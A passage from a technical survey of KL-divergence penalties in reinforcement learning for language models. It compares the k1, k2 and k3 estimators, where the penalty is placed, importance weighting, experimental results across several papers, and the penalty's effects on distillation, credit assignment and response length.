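If the code treats w as a fixed number, the δ terms don't cancel and the penalty is again the forward KL. The correction that Liu and colleagues recommend for k3 has this effect. They first convert each loss into its coefficient, which is 1 − δ for k3 and the log-ratio for k2, and then apply the importance weight and PPO's clipping as if the coefficient were a reward. This gives the reverse KL for k2 and a properly weighted forward KL for k3. Two implementations can therefore both correct k3 for old samples and still train towards different policies.

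With k1 in the reward, PPO needs no separate correction because it already multiplies the combined advantage by the ratio. Liu and colleagues advise recalculating the log-ratio on each pass through the batch, since the policy changes between passes.

Zhang and colleagues build these rules into a framework they call Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG), which derives the correct weights for forward and reverse penalties. Like KLPO, it uses π_old itself as the reference. For the reverse KL, the coefficient on ∇log π in the objective is

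w × (r − β log w)

and for the forward KL it is

w × r − β(w − 1)

The weight multiplies the reverse penalty because the reverse KL is an average over the current policy. The forward KL is already an average over π_old, so its penalty needs no weight. The loss that produces the forward penalty is k3 with w in place of δ.

Zhang and colleagues also equate k3 with the unnormalised KL, a version of the divergence for quantities that need not sum to one. This version adds Σ (π_ref − π) to the ordinary formula, which accounts for the extra term in k3. The sum is zero for probability distributions, so it doesn't change what the penalty measures.

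The weight in V3.2 covers a single token, so it corrects only for the change in how likely that token is in its context. It doesn't correct for the change in how likely the context itself is since the program sampled it. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that an unbiased correction needs the product of the ratios for every token up to that point. If each ratio is 1.01, the product after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000, and if each is 0.99, it is about 0.00004. A few responses would then dominate the update. Shah and colleagues say this variance makes exact weights impractical for long responses. V3.2's penalty is still a token-level loss, so it also leaves out each token's effect on later divergences.

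Importance weights also fail if the old policy could not have produced a token that the current one can. This happens when the sampler draws only from the most likely tokens, because it gives all the others a probability of zero while the policy being trained does not. DeepSeek records which tokens the sampler excluded at each position and excludes the same ones when it calculates π. It also drops responses with a negative advantage if the policy has moved too far from the one that generated them. RPG instead clips the weights, to between 0.8 and 1.28 in the main experiments, which introduces some bias.

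## What training runs show when the estimator changes

Training runs mostly behave as the gradients of the three formulas predict, but their results conflict on the choice most developers face, between k1 in the reward, as in PPO, and k3 in the loss, as in GRPO.

### Four configurations on the same problems

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. They varied the formula, its placement and β (0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1), and kept the rest of the training setup fixed. Responses could be up to 1,024 tokens long. They used each batch for a single update, so the samples always came from the current policy.

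| Configuration | Average gradient of the penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k3 in loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Zero | Unstable at two values of β for Qwen, and at all but 0.1 for Llama |
| k3 in reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

(For Qwen with k1 in the loss, the text of the paper gives the unstable values as 0.3 and 1, and a caption gives them as 0.1 and 1.)

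Where training with k1 in the loss stayed stable, Qwen scored about the same as with no penalty. In other runs k1 destabilized training, even though its gradient averages zero. That gradient is ∇log π, so putting k1 in the loss has the effect of subtracting β from every token's advantage. In these runs, a response's advantage was between −1 and 1, because it was the response's reward minus the average reward of the other responses to the same question. At β = 1, the update therefore lowers the probability of almost every token the policy has just sampled, even in correct answers. These pushes cancel over many samples, but a batch contains too few for them to cancel fully.

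With four updates per batch instead of one, Qwen collapsed at every β when k1 was in the loss. The pushes from k1 no longer cancel even on average. Suppose the policy gave token A a probability of 0.5 when it generated the batch, and an update has since raised that to 0.6. The gradient of log π with respect to A's log-odds now averages −0.1 over the old samples, so minimising the loss raises A's probability further. The term meant as a penalty pushes the policy further in whatever direction it has already moved. Training stayed stable with four updates per batch when k1 was in the reward.

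*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes a similar failure in diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. With k1 in the loss, the estimated divergence fell sharply below zero and the gradients grew without limit. k3 also failed, and training was stable only with k2.

Putting k3 in the reward may not always make training collapse. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* penalizes each token by the k3 values of the tokens after it, which also treats k3 as a constant rather than differentiating it. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way shows no sign of collapse in its benchmark scores. Because k3 is never negative, the penalty always pushes in the same direction, so the paper also tests subtracting an average value from it. For the reverse KL, this lowered the scores on five of six measures.

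### The gap between the stable configurations

During training, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss gave Qwen similar scores on MATH's own test set. Shah and colleagues also tested the models after 250 steps on two sets of mathematics questions and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, and k1 in the reward did better on all of them. The table gives the average relative gain of k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss at β = 0.05.

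| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

A relative gain of 19% would take a score of 50% to about 59.5%. Qwen improved mostly outside the subject it was trained on, while Llama improved mostly within it, so these runs can't show that a correct gradient mainly helps a model generalise. The science tests are also small, with 118, 113 and 165 questions. Shah and colleagues reduced the noise by sampling 32 answers to each question and using three seeds, but the results still depend heavily on a few hundred questions.

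In both configurations, a larger β lowered the scores. In another test, on predicting the inputs or outputs of short programs, a four-billion-parameter model did best with no penalty.

Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with the same formula in both the reward and the loss. This supplies both halves of the gradient, so k1 and k3 each give the gradient of the reverse KL. Both versions beat k3 in the loss alone, and k3 in both places had the best science scores of any configuration. So the problem with GRPO's penalty is the half of the gradient that differentiating k3 leaves out, not k3 itself.

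That still doesn't explain why the missing half matters. Adding it changes the direction of the KL divergence, the strength of the penalty at a given β, and whether the gradient for one token accounts for later tokens. Shah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the trained models. Using k3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower, as expected, and using k1 in the reward gave lower entropy. They concede that neither finding explains the difference in scores.

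### Changing only the direction

Liu and colleagues compared k2 and k3 in the loss, which keeps the placement fixed and changes the KL direction from reverse to forward. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on about 7,300 mathematics problems, again with one update per batch, and set β to 0.5. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Penalty | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
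|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| None | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

k1 in the loss again did about as well as no penalty, although late in training the larger model drifted further from the reference with it than without it. The surprise is that k2, which has the correct gradient, scored slightly below k3 in every column.

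The most likely reason is that k2 was the stronger penalty. It kept the policy closer to the reference, and at this β any effective penalty hurt performance, so the weaker one did better. Liu and colleagues still recommend k2 because training was steadier and the policy stayed close to the reference, as intended. But their result and that of Shah and colleagues are both weakened by comparing penalties at equal β, which doesn't make the penalties equally strong.

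The general scores also need careful interpretation. Before training, the larger model scored 18.2% on ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-option science questions on which guessing would score about 25%. Training on mathematics without a penalty raised this to 81.7%. The model can't have learned that much science from mathematics problems. More probably, it learned to finish its answers in a form that could be scored, and a strong penalty hindered this. The same effect may account for part of Qwen's 19% gain in the experiment of Shah and colleagues, because Qwen2.5-7B is also a base model. The Llama model, which gained only 3.65% on science, had already learned to follow instructions.

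### Noise and later tokens

In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) recommend a token-level penalty in the loss, the opposite of Shah and colleagues' conclusion about placement. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions using a search engine and tested it on seven question sets. Most of their runs used a reference whose parameters slowly follow the policy's, a continuous version of a reference reset.

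They also introduced a less noisy estimator. At each position, it calculates the divergence exactly over the most likely tokens, such as the top 32, and samples one more token to estimate the rest. This gives much of the benefit of using the whole vocabulary with a tiny fraction of the memory.

| Reference | Penalty in the loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | k3 | 31.2% |
| Moving | k3 | 34.8% |
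| Moving | Reverse KL, top tokens | 36.4% |
| Moving | Forward KL, top tokens | 42.3% |

k3 in the loss already has the gradient of the forward KL, so replacing it with the top-token version of the forward KL changes little except the noise. This replacement raised the score by 7.5 points. With the top-token estimator in both cases, switching from the reverse to the forward KL raised it by 5.9 points, although the case for a correct gradient favors the reverse KL. The reverse KL caught up, at 42.5%, when Zhang and Ba added a term that moves probability from the top tokens to the others, so it had probably scored lower because the policy had become too narrow.

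The evidence against putting the penalty in the reward is weaker. WARP, an earlier method that penalises the log-ratio of the whole response, scored 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO and 5.9% for the model before training. But WARP was designed as a complete method for RLHF, so its low score may have other causes.

Their argument is more convincing than that comparison. Over a long response, most of the penalty that a whole-response KL term assigns to each token is noise from later tokens. In the earlier example, this noise had a standard deviation of about 9.5 over 1,000 tokens, which at β = 0.05 adds noise of about 0.5 to a reward of 0 or 1. Over 16,000 tokens, the added noise would be about 1.9 at the same β, enough to obscure the reward, but about 0.04 at β = 0.001. So the 1,024-token limit in Shah and colleagues' main experiments favoured k1 in the reward, and their result may not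 hold at the same β for models that reason at length.

### Close to the reference and far from it

Tang and Munos avoided the problem of equal β by plotting the training reward against the divergence from the reference. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the same MATH problems. On this plot, a run with a penalty that is merely stronger moves more slowly along the same curve, while a run whose penalty leads to a better kind of policy reaches a higher reward at the same divergence.

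At β = 0.001, the correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave similar curves of reward against divergence. With k1 in the loss, the policy needed the most divergence to reach a given reward. Raising β let the policy reach the same reward at a lower divergence. This counts against the idea that the penalty is only a form of early stopping, because a program checked the answers and the extra reward per nat was real.

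Tang and Munos removed the reward and used the divergence alone to train an eight-billion-parameter model to match one with 70 billion parameters, a technique called distillation. The token-level version of the correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress. Accounting for each token's effect on later ones reduced the divergence faster, and reducing the noise in that estimate helped further. The test was somewhat unfair to k3 because it measured the reverse KL, whereas k3 in the loss minimises the forward KL.

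Tang and Munos suggest that the two results differ because the policies were at different distances from the reference. When a policy is near the reference, the direction of the KL penalty hardly matters. The table shows this for a reference that gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. The pull is how strongly each penalty draws the log-odds of token A back towards the reference.

| Policy's probability for A | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Reverse pull | Forward pull |
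|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

The penalties are interchangeable at 0.55, but at 0.99 the forward KL pulls about ten times as hard. A model that starts as a copy of its reference begins at the top of this table, while a small model learning from a separate, much larger one may begin at the bottom. Tang and Munos expect the choice to matter more in long reinforcement learning runs, where the policy can move far from the reference, but they didn't test this.

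Distance from the reference alone doesn't explain the gap that Shah and colleagues found. Their β was at least 50 times larger, which should have kept the policy closer to the reference and made the two penalties more alike. But a larger β also makes the penalty a bigger part of every update, so a small difference between penalties has more effect. Shah and colleagues also compared scores after a fixed number of steps, not at a fixed divergence. Their two configurations could lie on the same curve of score against divergence, with k3 in the loss not as far along it. If so, a developer could close the gap by lowering β for k3. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because both configurations did best at 0.05, the smallest β that Shah and colleagues tried in these runs.

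### Training on stale samples

In asynchronous training, which is common in large runs, each batch comes from a policy that is several updates old. Shah and colleagues tested this setting with a lag of 10 and β = 0.005, training Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic.

Training became unstable without a penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss each prevented this, and k1 in the reward again gave better scores in the final mathematics and science tests. However, Shah and colleagues note that penalised training needs regular reference resets to match the performance of unpenalised training.

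None of the four configurations gives the exact gradient when the samples are old, so a correct gradient can't explain why these runs stayed stable. A simpler explanation is that the penalty kept both the current policy and the older one near the same reference, and therefore near each other, so the old samples still resembled what the current policy would write. If so, either direction of KL should work, provided β is large enough.

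A later test in *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) supports that condition. It applied the advice of Shah and colleagues to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics at a lag of 12. The researchers added the penalty to the reward with β = 0.001, on top of a method that already reweights old responses. Training still collapsed, and the best accuracy before the collapse was lower than without the penalty. This β was a fifth of the one that had worked, but the model, task and algorithm also differed, so β may not be the only reason.

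Penalising divergence from a fixed reference only indirectly keeps the current policy near the one that generated the samples. KLPO, Zhang's algorithm for agents, limits that gap directly by penalising divergence from the sampling policy.

### Evidence from larger models

These reinforcement learning comparisons of estimators all used models with at most eight billion parameters, and most used mathematics problems. No replication on a much larger model seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest work is *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), which includes tests on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. It penalizes divergence from the sampling policy and multiplies each token's penalty by the size of that token's advantage. Removing this weight lowered performance and made training unstable. This suggests that the balance between penalty and reward at each token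 also matters at larger scale, but it doesn't show whether k1 or k3 is better.

Developers have changed their practice without such a test. DeepSeek uses an importance-weighted k3 in V3.2, a far larger model, and *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) adopts the same formula to stabilise training on logic puzzles. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide published in November, recommends putting the penalty in the reward until software libraries include the weighted version. It says k1 in the reward has a large relative advantage on subjects other than the one used in training. Shah and colleagues found this with Qwen2.5-7B but not with Llama.

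The guide also warns that the same recipe gives different results in three popular libraries because their defaults combine per-token losses differently. A difference of a few points between two papers' results for the same estimator may come from these defaults.

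## The penalty as the only reward given at every token

In most training runs, the task reward comes only at the end of a response, while the penalty has a value at every token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* therefore describes the penalty as a source of credit assignment, which means working out how much each token contributed to the result. An ordinary penalty assigns credit for divergence from the reference, not for solving the task.

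### A four-token example

Suppose the policy writes four tokens with log-ratios of 0.2, −0.1, 1.5 and 0. The checker gives a final reward of 1, and β is 0.1. When k1 is part of the reward, as in PPO, each token receives −0.1 times its log-ratio, and the last token also receives the checker's reward of 1.

| Token | Log-ratio | Reward | Sum from this token on | Same sum if the answer were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
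| 1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.86 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.15 | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A policy gradient update weights each token by the sum of rewards from that token on, usually after subtracting a baseline. The final reward makes up most of each sum and is the same for all four tokens, so the sums differ only because of the penalty.

Token 3 stands out because the policy gives it about 4.5 times as much probability as the reference does. The penalty is 0.15 whether the token is the step that solved the problem or only a change from "therefore" to "so". If the answer had been wrong, every sum would be lower by 1 and the differences between tokens would be the same. So the penalty shows where the policy departed from the reference, but not whether the departure helped.

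Training can still determine whether token 3 helps by comparing many responses with and without it. The penalty only sets how much the token must add to the average reward to be worth using.

### Dense rewards and dense training signals

A reward is dense if it arrives at every token. A training signal can be dense even when the reward is not, because PPO's critic spreads the final reward over the tokens. *TPPO* (2026) shows that when the only reward comes at the end, a token's true advantage is the change it makes in the probability of success.

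Suppose there is no penalty and the chance of success in the example is 50% at the start, 50% after token 1, 40% after token 2, 90% after token 3 and 100% at the end. The advantages are then 0, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Unlike the penalty, they measure how much each token changes the chance of success. If token 3 had only changed the wording, its advantage would be close to zero.

*VAGEN* (2025), which trains agents that handle images over several turns, uses both token-level and turn-level signals. Within a turn, the KL penalty is the only reward a token receives. The algorithm adds the differences between the critic's predictions before and after each token. The last token of an action also receives an advantage for the whole turn.

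This only works if the critic is accurate. When PPO computes a token's advantage, it usually gives less weight to later changes in the critic's prediction. The weight typically shrinks by a factor of 0.95 per token, so a change 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6%, and the advantage depends mostly on the critic's estimates just after the token. *TPPO* warns that errors in these nearby estimates can distort the update.

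GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Clipping and importance weights, which correct for stale samples, can change how much the reward affects a token's update, but neither depends on how much the token contributed to the answer. The KL penalty is the only other term that treats the tokens of a response differently.

Tokens with equal advantages still don't affect the update equally. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, which is 0.01 for a token at 0.99 and 0.9 for a token at 0.1. Low-probability tokens therefore have much larger effects on the update, even though they aren't necessarily important. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) addresses this problem.

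### Groups in which every response scores the same

*ExTra* (2026) proves that when every response in a GRPO group earns the same reward, the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty contributes to the gradient. Without a penalty, these groups contribute nothing. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls the prompts that produce such groups zero-variance prompts.

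Ties are common early and late in training. When the policy gives 16 responses to a question, all 16 are right 19% of the time if its accuracy is 90%, 85% if it is 99%, and 98% if it is 99.9%. All 16 are wrong with the same frequencies if its accuracy is 10%, 1% and 0.1%, respectively.

When the policy almost always solves a question, the penalty pulls it back towards a reference that may solve the question less often. Suppose the reference is right 10% of the time, the policy is right 99% of the time, and β is 0.04. With the reverse KL gradient, the penalty gives each correct response a weight of about −0.09, which makes it slightly less likely. This effect is self-limiting, because once a single wrong answer appears in a group of 16, that answer gets an advantage of about −3.9 and the reward pushes the policy back towards correct answers.

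The penalty can also help here by restoring some of the variety that earlier training removed. In the earlier example with two correct answers, A and B, training without a penalty made A far more dominant than it was under the reference. When every response is correct, both answers get the same reward, and the penalty makes A less likely and B more likely.

A question that the policy always fails has no such safeguard. Suppose the policy has learned from other questions to check its work, and does so on a harder question but does not yet reach the right answer. All the responses score zero, and the penalty makes checking less likely. No reward on that question opposes the penalty, although rewards on other questions may, because the same parameters produce all the answers. In effect, the update trains the policy to fail in the same way as the reference. At β = 0.001 this pull is very weak,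 but it acts in a consistent direction whenever the question comes up.

Developers can avoid the problem by dropping tied groups, as DAPO and ProRL do. ProRL's penalty therefore acts mainly on questions where the reward also affects the update.

Learned reward models rarely give exact ties, but similar scores cause a milder version of the same problem. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the reward's gradient becomes very small when the responses a policy is likely to write have similar scores, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance in scores. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times higher. The penalty's gradient doesn't depend on that variance, so its share of the update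 grows as the scores get closer together.

### The log-ratio as a soft advantage

The log-ratio does measure how much a token helps in one case, when training has reached the optimal policy π*. Then β times a token's log-ratio equals its advantage, provided the return includes the penalty.

To see why, let V*(s) be the highest expected reward, minus penalties, that any policy can earn from the text s onward. Let Q*(s, a) be the same quantity after adding token a, but before paying the penalty for a. Choosing the next token is then a small version of the problem solved earlier for whole responses, with Q* in place of the reward. The solution has the same form:

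π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q*(s, a)/β) / Z(s), where V*(s) = β log Z(s)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is the soft advantage, which is the value of choosing token a minus the value of the position before it. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) both derive this result. The reward is zero for every token but the last, so for those tokens Q*(s_t, y_t) equals V*(s_{t+1}), and β times the log-ratio is the change in V* from one position to the next.

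With a reward of 1 or 0, V* depends only on β and on c, the chance that the reference would reach a correct answer from that point:

V*(s) = β log [1 − c + c · exp(1/β)]

At β = 0.1, a token that raises the chance of success c from 10% to 50% has an optimal log-ratio of 1.61, almost exactly log 5. A token that halves c has an optimal log-ratio of about −0.69.

If the policy in the four-token example were optimal, its log-ratios would imply that the reference's chance of success was 20% at the start, 25% after token 1, 22% after token 2 and 100% after token 3. Token 3 would then be the step that solved the problem rather than a change of wording.

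But this information would be no use for further training. At the optimum, the sums in the table (0.84, 0.86, 0.85 and 1.00) are the values V* at the four positions, so subtracting those values as a baseline leaves zero for every token. The penalty subtracts the log-ratio, which reflects what the policy has already learned. For token 3, this exactly offsets the token's benefit, so the policy stops changing.

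This interpretation is much weaker when the policy is not optimal. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward, so a policy's log-ratios can always be read as advantages for that reward. But that reward may have nothing to do with the task. Early in training, or after random drift, there is no reason to expect it to match the task's reward.

Kim and colleagues identify another limit, which is that the log-ratio compares possible next tokens in the same context but leaves out a term that depends on the context itself. That term cancels when comparing two complete responses to the same prompt, but not when comparing two unfinished responses, one of which may already be in a better position. *TreeBoN* (2024) adds up the log-ratios so far, which gives V* at the current position minus V* at the start and recovers the missing term if the policy is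 optimal.

Some practical evidence suggests that trained models come close enough for this to be useful. Rafailov and colleagues used a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy's log-ratios to human preferences. They got meaningfully better results by searching among several partial responses for the most probable continuation than by ordinary generation.

### A teacher in place of the reference

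The log-ratio becomes a useful guide to the task when it compares the policy with a better model. On-policy distillation does this by replacing the reference with a teacher. The policy, or student, writes a response, and each token's advantage is

A_t = log π_teacher(y_t | s_t) − log π(y_t | s_t)

This is the k1 penalty with a different reference, β set to 1 and no other reward. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, notes that it can be a one-line change to a program that already has a KL penalty. Its example is a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, which a four-billion-parameter student treated as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

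The same report includes a direct comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab trained an eight-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems for 70 steps with an ordinary sparse reward. It then used the trained model as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model, which matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps. The lab estimates that the distillation needed 50 to 100 times less computation.

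These figures don't include training the teacher. The teacher had already learned the strategy from the sparse reward, and distillation only copied it. So the experiment shows that a dense signal can greatly speed up learning when the model providing it can already do the task. A penalty towards the starting model is just as dense, but the policy began as a copy of that model, so the penalty adds no new information about the task.

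Another experiment in the report tested the pull towards an earlier model on its own. Training Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Thinking Machines Lab then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the trained model on general chat prompts. Instruction following recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%. The update had the same form as the penalty in a tied group, and it was useful here because the original model was better at following instructions.

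Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show how distillation fits the usual objective. For any reference model,

−KL(π ‖ π_teacher) = E[log (π_teacher / π_ref)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term on the right is a reward at every token, equal to the teacher's log-ratio, and the second is the usual penalty with β = 1. The reference cancels, so the choice of reference makes no difference. The two log-ratios are easy to confuse. Training adds the teacher's log-ratio, which carries information about the task, and subtracts the policy's.

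Yang and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a factor λ, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as setting β to 1/λ. If the teacher is the optimal policy for some reward and some β, the new optimal policy is the one that the same reward would give at β/λ. They tested this by distilling a four-billion-parameter model from copies of itself that they had trained by reinforcement learning.

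| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Distilled, λ = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Distilled, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

With λ = 1.25, the student scored slightly higher than its teachers. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher's score only to 46.9%. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and scores fell. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student had begun to exploit errors that made some tokens' log-ratios too large.

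This qualifies a claim by Thinking Machines Lab that the distillation signal is "unhackable". At λ = 1, the student does best by matching the teacher, so there is little to exploit. Above 1, the teacher's log-ratio is an imperfect reward like any other. Even at λ = 1, the teacher has to score text it would not have written, and *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) argues that its guidance becomes less reliable further into the student's response.

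It is also unclear whether the penalty on each token should include the divergence at later tokens. Thinking Machines Lab counted only the divergence at the current token and found no benefit from including later ones. Tang and Munos did find a benefit in their distillation experiment.

### Charging tokens for later divergence

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* includes the later tokens for an ordinary penalty towards the reference. Its method, FRPO, restores the future log-ratios that a penalty in the loss leaves out. Each token's advantage is

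response's GRPO advantage − β × (log-ratio of this token + log-ratios of all later tokens)

If the four-token response has a GRPO advantage of 1, the values for its tokens are again 0.84, 0.86, 0.85 and 1.00. FRPO thus gives GRPO the same token-level credit assignment that PPO has with k1 in the reward, but without a critic.

FRPO subtracts the penalty after GRPO has rescaled the rewards, and this order matters. Suppose four responses are all correct and their penalties are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. If the program subtracted these from the rewards first, and GRPO then divided by the standard deviation, the advantages would be 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Tiny differences in divergence would have as much influence as the difference between right and wrong answers. Halving β would change nothing, because it would halve the standard deviation too. Every token in a response would also get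 the same advantage, so the penalty would no longer distinguish between tokens.

When the researchers put the penalty in the reward before rescaling, training collapsed at all three model sizes they tried. This is compatible with the stable runs of Shah and colleagues, who also put k1 in the reward but subtracted an average without dividing by the standard deviation.

The researchers trained Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems. The table averages the models' results on six test sets, where a problem counts as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

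| Method | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.2% | 47.5% | 55.6% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 49.5% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| GRPO, penalty in the loss | 50.9% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| FRPO | 52.2% | 66.6% | 72.6% |

FRPO did best at the smallest and largest sizes, and by a wide margin at the largest. At four billion parameters, the ordinary penalty in the loss did slightly better than FRPO. It also scored nine points higher than no penalty at that size, but almost three points lower at 30 billion. These reversals suggest that chance differences between training runs may be large. The reported standard deviations come from resampling the models' answers, so they don't measure those differences.

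FRPO penalizes an early token for the divergence that tends to follow it, which attributes the penalty more accurately. But even if the gain at 30 billion parameters is real, FRPO doesn't identify which tokens helped solve the problem. Information about success still comes only from the shared advantage.

### Sparing the critical tokens

Another approach weakens the penalty where the policy most needs to change. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied this with an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model that learned to add numbers by writing out each step. They trained it on numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

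Before reinforcement learning, the model got 49% of sums with two eight-digit numbers right. Most of its mistakes came from treating a number as shorter at the few points where it had to copy an extra digit. Vassoyan and colleagues call these points critical tokens. A mistake at one of them always made the final answer wrong, and the model's predictions were noticeably less certain there than elsewhere.

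They therefore multiplied each token's penalty by the reference's certainty, raised to a power. Certainty is 1 when the reference puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it gives every token the same probability. In the main test the power was 150, so a token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps 86% of its penalty, one at 0.99 keeps 22%, and one at 0.87 keeps less than a billionth. In this model, certainty was about 0.13 lower at the critical tokens than at the others, so the critical tokens were almost free of the penalty.

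The model with the weighted penalty learned eight-digit addition significantly better. Its probability of choosing correctly at critical tokens rose steadily, whereas with the standard penalty that probability often fell back to where it had started.

The standard penalty may have done badly because it was too strong. The coefficient was 5, and the reward was at most 1. According to the formula for π*, a uniform penalty of that size lets training multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most 1.22, which would raise 49% accuracy to about 54%. A much smaller coefficient might have worked as well as the weighting, but Vassoyan and colleagues don't report that comparison.

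Their tests of other powers suggest that the penalty on the remaining tokens was useful. Powers from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the standard penalty, though the error margins over nine random seeds were wide. Performance began to decline at 1,000 and dropped sharply at 10,000. At that power, even a token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps less than 0.01% of its penalty, so the run had almost no penalty.

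The weighting relies on the reference being uncertain where it is likely to be wrong. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the weighting doesn't help when the reference is confidently wrong, because the penalty then stays at nearly full strength on the token that has to change. They also chose a task with a fixed written format, where the critical tokens are easy to find. In open-ended text, a reference can be uncertain because there are many good ways to continue, and the weighting would relax the penalty there too.

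## Effects on response length and entropy

When the KL penalty is part of the reward, every extra token can add to a response's total penalty. If β is 0.05 and the policy diverges from the reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token response loses 0.1 and a 2,000-token response loses 1.0. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1.0, the longer response loses all of it. Whether the penalty shortens responses therefore depends on whether the program puts it in the reward or the loss, and on whether it averages the penalty over tokens. Many developers also expect the penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied, but that depends largely on how varied the reference's outputs are.

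### The price of a longer response

When token penalties are summed, the total is the average penalty times the response's length. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which describes a method for pulling a policy towards a teacher model, therefore treats the effective strength of a summed penalty as β times the length. The table gives the total penalty when the average divergence is 0.01 nats per token.

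| Response length, tokens | β = 0.05 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 32,768 | 16.4 | 0.33 |

The response length in the table's last row is realistic. The *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used training library from Hugging Face, gives settings for reproducing R1-Zero with up to 32,768 tokens per response and a β of 0.001. Those settings use GRPO, which puts the penalty in the loss, so the penalty amount in the table doesn't apply to them.

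The placement of the KL penalty matters because a penalty in the reward can discourage longer responses. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. The policy has written 200 tokens and can either stop or check its work for another 1,800, with an average KL of 0.01 per token. At β = 0.05, checking adds a penalty of 0.9, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 90 percentage points. At β = 0.001, the threshold is 1.8 points.

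A token-level loss creates no such pressure, because it leaves out each token's effect on later divergence. Where the policy could stop, the loss compares only the two models' next-token probabilities, including that of the end-of-text token. If these match, the penalty has no effect on the probability of stopping, however far the policy would diverge afterwards. The loss can still affect length. If the reference usually stops after one attempt, a policy that learns to check its work has to make stopping less likely at that point, and the penalty opposes this change.

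GRPO in its original form also divides each response's loss by the response's length. Each token in a 10,000-token response therefore gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. This applies to both the reward term and the KL penalty, so the balance between them within a response stays the same. The division still affects length through the reward term, because each token of a long wrong answer is discouraged less than each token of a short one. Responses may therefore grow longer under GRPO for reasons unrelated to the KL penalty.

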